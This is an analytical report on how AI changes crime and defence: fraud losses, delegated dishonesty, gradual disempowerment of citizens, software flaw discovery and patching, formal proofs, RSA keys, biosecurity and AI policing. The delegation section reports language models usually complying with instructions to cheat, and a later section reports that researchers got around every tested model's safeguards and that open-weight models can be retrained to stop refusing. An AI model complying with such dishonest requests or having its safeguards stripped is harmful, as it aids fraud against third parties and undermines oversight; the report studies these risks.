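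Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. More than 22,000 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 per cent of the total. That share is probably too low because many victims cannot tell whether AI wrote a message or cloned a voice. Both totals also omit losses that victims never reported.

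Reported losses were rising quickly long before such tools were common. They roughly tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then doubled by 2025. They grew by an average of about 43 per cent a year before AI chatbots spread and 27 per cent a year afterwards. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals do not show a surge that began with AI.

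It is even harder to show that AI has made fraudsters less likely to be caught. Many already worked from countries whose police would not pursue them. Automation increases the gain from fraud, since one person can approach thousands of victims. It also leaves more traces, but these help only if they lead to someone the police can arrest.

Forged evidence could protect violent offenders as well as fraudsters. A killer might fake an alibi, frame somebody else or dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether dismissing real evidence as fake works for politicians, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians regained some support by calling a written report of a scandal false, but the same claim did not work against video. Convincing fake videos were rarer at the time, so the result may not last.

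Courts have other ways to test a recording, including phone records, witnesses and the history of the file. Physical violence leaves blood, weapons and a body, which AI cannot edit. There is little sign so far that forged recordings have helped many killers escape conviction. Police can also use AI to search evidence more quickly, so AI could either increase or reduce serious violence.

### Conscience at a distance

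Some people will let a machine do something dishonest that they would not do themselves. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, people earned more for reporting a higher die roll, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves.

Some participants instead had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. About three-quarters stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. Roughly half did when they chose example data for the machine to learn from. When they only set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest. People seem to cheat more readily when they can benefit without explicitly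 telling the machine to lie.

The researchers also compared how people and language models responded to instructions. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when told to cheat as much as possible, human agents often refused, while the models usually complied. Adding a specific prohibition to the models' instructions reduced compliance, though usually not to zero. Delegating to a machine can therefore remove the agent's resistance as well as the instructor's discomfort.

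Misreporting a die roll for a small payment is far from violence. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, participants were told they were giving another person electric shocks. About 65 per cent continued to the maximum shock when the victim was in another room, and 30 per cent did so when they had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate. When someone else delivered the shocks and participants only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Later historians found that Milgram's staff departed from the script and that some participants doubted the shocks were real, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

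The two sets of experiments are consistent, because distance and delegation both made harmful acts easier. But the attackers who matter most for mass killing have already overcome their consciences. Weaker restraint would probably have a larger effect on ordinary fraud, harassment and cruelty by officials, where many more people hesitate.

### Do states need their citizens?

Governments had practical reasons to build the courts and police that protect people. The historian Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and soldiers for war and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Those bargains helped produce parliaments, legal rights and public services. A ruler whose revenue depends on productive subjects also loses money when they are killed.

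Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove these reasons without any sudden takeover. If AI does most of the work, a government can raise its revenue from the companies that own the AI. If AI also runs the bureaucracy and the armed forces, the government no longer needs citizens to serve in them. Strikes and refusals to serve then lose their force. Countries that keep people in these jobs may fall behind those that don't, so even well-meaning leaders would feel pressure to replace people too.

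The process could also reinforce itself. Companies that depend less on human workers and customers would have more money to influence laws, while AI-written news and entertainment might make the change seem natural. Voters could keep their formal rights but find them harder to use. This matters for public safety because a state that is still able to protect its people could lose its reasons to do so.

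Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, though they still need human soldiers and officials. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing resource income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy with a generous welfare state after it became rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. The comparison suggests that existing institutions matter a great deal.

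Democracies protect many people who pay little tax and cannot fight, including children and the very old, which is evidence against the idea that states value only useful citizens. But those people have relatives who work and vote, and most workers expect to grow old. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its people if hardly any of them were economically necessary.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted technical progress while human power declines. This assumption may not hold, because advanced AI needs chip factories, electricity and political order, and a society in which most people were losing their livelihoods might not supply them reliably. Unrest could slow AI development before citizens lost their leverage. But it could also lead a government to automate its police sooner, so the objection weakens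 the scenarios without ruling them out.

Kulveit and his colleagues describe a believable mechanism, but it is still a forecast, because every government still depends on human taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The evidence from oil states is too mixed to give it much support.

### Observed erosion and forecasts

The table ranks the conditions by how strong the evidence is that AI has already weakened them. The order involves some judgement, especially in the middle.

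| Condition | Erosion observed by late 2026 | Still a forecast | Strength of evidence for erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can recognise whom they are dealing with | impersonation in fraud, with hundreds of millions of dollars in reported AI-related losses | violent offenders escaping punishment through forged evidence | strong for fraud, weak for violence |
| Large crimes need accomplices | single offenders doing a team's work in computer crime | physical mass attacks or repression with few human helpers | fairly strong for computer crime, weak elsewhere |
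| Dangerous skills are scarce | large gains for novices in computer-based biology | novices making biological weapons | strong on computers, unsettled in the laboratory |
| Conscience restrains people | more cheating for small sums in experiments | more serious violence through delegation | moderate for dishonesty, weak for violence |
| States need their citizens | no clear case | governments neglecting people they no longer need | weak |
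| Fissile material is scarce | no clear case | AI-assisted theft of material | very weak |

A ranking by danger would look different. The evidence is strongest for fraud, which kills few people directly, whereas a biological attack or a government that no longer depends on its citizens could kill millions. Evidence is easiest to collect when the harm is frequent and survivable. The FBI can count a million complaints a year, but researchers cannot wait for a series of biological attacks before deciding whether the skill required is still a barrier.

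Trials can partly fill that gap if they keep up with the models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared only in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' mistakes followed in November.

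## Which defences can grow as fast as AI-enabled attacks?

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, so whether defences keep pace depends partly on what happens when both sides become more capable at once. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines this using simple models of invasion and computer attack. In both models, when the two sides invest more, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

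### When more effort favours defenders

The computing model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

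| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds offers a way in. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, it has found most of those the attacker finds. The defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is finite.

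An army too small to cover the whole border it defends faces a similar problem, because the attacker can concentrate on a gap, as Germany did in 1940 by going around France's Maginot Line. If both armies grow, the defender can close the gaps, and troops behind cover can usually hold off a somewhat larger force.

The model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds and that programmers add no new ones during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that automated searching would clearly favour defence in the long run only if defenders found most flaws faster than new ones appeared. Even a very thorough search can leave enough flaws for an attack. If a large system has 10,000 flaws and each side independently finds 99 per cent of them, the defender misses 100 and the attacker can expect to find 99 of those. The attacker may need only one.

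If attackers and defenders search with similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves attackers fewer that only they know about. This helps defenders only if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the patching backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company let a group of technology and security firms use Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model, which it had not released to the public (Nolan, 2026). According to Willison (2026), the purpose was to give the software industry time to prepare.

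Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower than discovery. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to a running count by Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unreviewed, to the people who maintain 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight. At that rate, a defender who found 90 of 100 flaws would have repaired 11. An attacker who also found 90 could then use about 80 of them, compared with nine if the defender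 had repaired every flaw it found.

The true repair rate is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports were recent. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos.

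In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would tell attackers about it. Outsiders have to take much of its count of flaws on trust for now, but the company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which will let them check later that it has not altered the record.

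Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, partly supports Schneier. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these tests, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is very thoroughly checked software.

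A model that writes better attacks helps attackers more directly than defenders, though a working attack also shows a busy maintainer that a flaw is real. The head start was short in any case. Five weeks after the launch, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that an OpenAI model was as good as Mythos at both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos kept a clear lead in exploiting them, and that some comparisons used an early, weaker version of it.

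Later models may leave even less time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

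### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can show that a program will never fail in a particular way, for any input within a stated range. Searching for flaws cannot show this, because some may remain however many are found. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 operating system kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, but verifying it took around 20 person-years.

Writing proofs suits AI because mistakes do little damage. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

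Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, and says that Claude also found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them. Nobody could read that much proof, but people need to trust only the program that checks the proofs and the statement of what Claude proved.

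That statement is fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the code will not crash or misuse memory when run through 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of computer.

Many serious flaws don't cause crashes, so a proof that a program cannot crash does not rule them out. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The library would have accepted the forgery without crashing. To rule out this flaw by proof, someone would first have to define exactly which certificates the library should accept. Proofs about software also cannot stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

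Where a proof does apply, it keeps working against stronger attackers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee model a contest in which AI improves both attack and defence. Measures that remove a dangerous option keep their value, while detection loses value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep rebuilding it. Part of this result follows from the economists' assumption that nobody can catch an irreversible action in time. The contrast still seems right, since a virus scanner needs constant updating, whereas a program with no memory errors stays safe from attacks that exploit them, however capable the attacker.

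### Longer RSA keys

Encryption is the best example of a defence that can outgrow attacks with little extra computation. In RSA, a widely used system, the owner of a key publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can forge the owner's signature or read messages encrypted with the key.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Claude's help on 19 September 2026. Eisele (2026) says in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, and that the work took ten days and about 30 chip-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running at once. The factorisation was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Both records came from better engineering rather than new mathematics.

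The work needed to factor a number N by the best published method grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The owner's work in using the key grows only as about the cube of its length. The table compares both with an 896-bit key.

| Key length in bits | Attacker's work | Owner's work |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | 12 |
| 3,072 | about 10^17 | 40 |

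The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure of 35 billion. With the same software, Weis's chips would need about ten months to factor a 1,024-bit number and about a billion years to factor a 2,048-bit one. Moving from a 1,024-bit key to a 2,048-bit key multiplies the owner's work by eight and the attacker's by more than a billion. If AI cut the work of factoring by a factor of a thousand, the same chips would still need about a million years to break the longer key.

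Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. American federal agencies had to stop signing with such keys after 2013, but some old devices still rely on them, and replacing the key can mean replacing the device. Switching to a longer key also doesn't protect messages that somebody copied years ago, because those copies keep their original encryption.

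The advantage depends on nobody finding a much better way to factor large numbers. A large quantum computer would provide one, which is why the American standards agency NIST plans to discourage RSA from 2030 and forbid it from 2035. RSA's main replacements are based on the mathematics of lattices instead. By December 2026 a panel of cryptographers was assessing findings by Anthropic about lattice methods too. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. Encryption can therefore stay ahead of faster computers almost indefinitely, but a single mathematical discovery could break it.

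### Organisations that update slowly

Patches, proofs and longer keys protect only the organisations that adopt them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in security over the past year.

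This neglect may have been rational. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they chose targets that paid well. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $10,000 of expert labour and has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, which is less than the labour cost, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attempt it. If AI cuts the labour cost to $1,000, the same attack brings an average profit of $4,000, and the company becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed.

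Attackers can also move faster than these companies. The security company VulnCheck reported in 2025 that, among flaws with confirmed attacks, 28.3 per cent were exploited within 24 hours of disclosure. That is worrying for a business that takes two weeks to install an update, since a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, states that the same percentage of all catalogued flaws "are now exploited within 24 hours of disclosure", but that cannot be true because attackers never use most of them.

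*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that many companies will spend more only after an attack has hurt them. Customers bear much of the loss when a company leaks their data, just as car owners bore the losses from thefts that manufacturers could have prevented. Automatic updates would help because each business would not have to act, but they are harder to use in hospitals and factories, where an update can interrupt equipment that has to keep running. The average company could therefore become less safe even as the best-protected become safer than ever.

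### Defences against a pathogen

Defenders have fewer of these advantages in biology, where they cannot update immune systems remotely as they can software. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that attackers currently have the advantage, because a contagious agent spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale.

| Defence | Speed | Cost | Coverage | Legal status in early 2026 |
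|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | works before an attack | low, mainly software and staff time | orders from companies that screen | largely voluntary in the United States and European Union |
| Early detection | days to weeks after the first infections | moderate, but continuous | potentially any pathogen with genetic material in the samples | public programmes, with no general duty to run them |
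| Vaccines | 11 months for Covid-19, with a target of 100 days | billions of dollars | usually one pathogen or a few related ones | regulators can authorise emergency use |
| Air cleaning and masks | immediate if already in place | tens of dollars for a reusable mask, much more to equip a room | most airborne pathogens | workplace rules for masks, voluntary standards for cleaning air of germs |

Screening is the cheapest of the four, and it could stop an attack before anyone is infected. Its main weakness is that companies use it inconsistently, as was clear when 36 of them supplied the 1918 influenza sequence. Defenders can also update it. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After the makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per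 cent of the versions most likely to work.

Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA carefully bear the expense and may lose customers to those that don't, so voluntary rules give them a reason to screen less. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 told officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. A law covering every supplier would help more than better screening software, though it would not stop someone who already has a pathogen.

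Early detection works by sequencing the genetic material in waste water, or in swabs from travellers, and looking for new sequences that are becoming more common. If an outbreak doubles every four days, finding it at a tenth of the size gives about 13 more days to respond. AI can help sort the data, but people still have to collect samples, pay for sequencing and act on a warning.

Better design alone is not enough to make vaccines available quickly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. A Western regulator first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December, after months of trials and preparation for manufacturing. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of that time. The 100-day target of CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, depends on preparing trials and factories in advance.

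Masks and cleaner air can slow an outbreak until vaccines are ready. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every four days reaches about 33 million people in 100 days. If masks and cleaner air lengthen the doubling time to eight days, it reaches about 5,800 people in the same period. Real outbreaks do not grow this smoothly, but a modest reduction in spread makes a large difference when it starts early.

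Like a proof, these barriers block a whole class of threats without anyone needing to know which one is coming. A good mask filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Far-UVC light is a promising way to clean air, because it kills microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal light. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that it cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 per cent within five minutes. Offices and trains are harder to protect than a test chamber, and researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure to the light and to the ozone that the lamps produce.

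The physical barriers grow slowly because people have to buy and install them before they are needed, and AI does little to change that. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks that a severe pandemic would require. Unless governments pay for such barriers in advance, faster AI progress probably favours the attacker in biology, at least for the next few years.

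### How much time can restrictions buy?

Since many defences take years to build, AI companies and governments can also try to delay the threat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons.

These safeguards, which include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running separate filters over its answers, can improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report says that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the expert time needed to get around those on biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The extra time would discourage a casual user more than a determined group.

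Filters on a company's servers do not prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because users run it themselves. They can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed models. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to mean that governments no longer think they can keep strong hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

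If Toner's "adaptation buffer" between warning and spread lasts only some months, it is long enough for some defences but not others. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, once a maintainer gets to it, and the industry's usual deadline for keeping a flaw secret is 90 days. A careful software company can do a lot in some months, but re-equipping the ventilation in schools and hospitals would take years.

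Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions become harder to maintain as more developers reach the frontier, and that they block good uses as well as bad ones. They therefore want society to assume that each capability will spread and to prepare for it. Delaying the spread can still help, but how much depends on what defenders do with the time.

Amodei proposed a more deliberate delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading AI companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and governments would be able to block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

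Sacks has a point, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and the waiting period would most burden companies at the frontier, including Amodei's own, while giving others time to catch up.

The harder problem is whether developers elsewhere would wait too. If open-weight developers depend on copying the leading developers, a 90-day delay by the leaders delays everyone and gives defenders 90 more days. If they make progress independently, dangerous capabilities spread as soon as they would have without the delay, but the leaders reach them later, so defenders have less warning and less time to use the best models first. Open-weight developers probably do some of both, so the delay would give defenders less than 90 extra days unless other countries adopted it.

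### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers rely too much on safeguards inside the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that a model often lacks the information to tell good uses from bad. For example, a fraudulent email may have the same wording as an honest marketing message. The danger lies in the link or attachment, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the text. An email provider can scan the link, and a browser can block the fake website it leads to.

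This is persuasive for fraud and much of computer crime, where an attack has to pass through systems that defenders control. It also avoids punishing security researchers, who need models to examine flaws. The same reasoning applies to DNA screening, which works whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

The argument is weaker where no dependable barrier exists downstream. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, the remaining defences are slow and incomplete, so safeguards on models are valuable even if they stop only some attackers. Defences outside the model also depend on the same slow-moving companies and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safeguards on models are not enough on their own, which is a reason to build other defences quickly, but not to remove the safeguards before those defences exist.

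### AI-assisted policing

Police could use AI to read seized messages, trace payments and search video far faster than detectives can. If the cost of an investigation fell as quickly as the cost of an attack, the risk of being caught might not fall as the number of attackers grew.

The gains are clearest when police know whom they are looking for. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live cameras to scan more than three million faces and compare them with lists of wanted people. The force reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. That is few false alerts for so many faces, but the force was judging its own system.

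Predicting crimes by unknown people has worked much worse. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that a commercial system had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime. The preventive policing that Bostrom describes would have to find someone who is planning a first attack alone and is not on any list of wanted people.

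AI also does not easily replace police officers on the street, who seem to prevent killings mainly by being there. It could free them from paperwork, but AI software did not help officers write reports any faster in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, published by Ian Adams and colleagues in 2024. The software has improved since the trial, so the result may not hold for newer tools.

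The same systems can make repression easier. Leaked Chinese documents show that a policing platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

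Legal limits can reduce that danger where courts are independent. The European Union's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires approval beforehand. These limits make surveillance slower and less complete, so an attacker will sometimes get through. They also work only if the government obeys the courts, and a later government could keep the cameras and repeal the limits.
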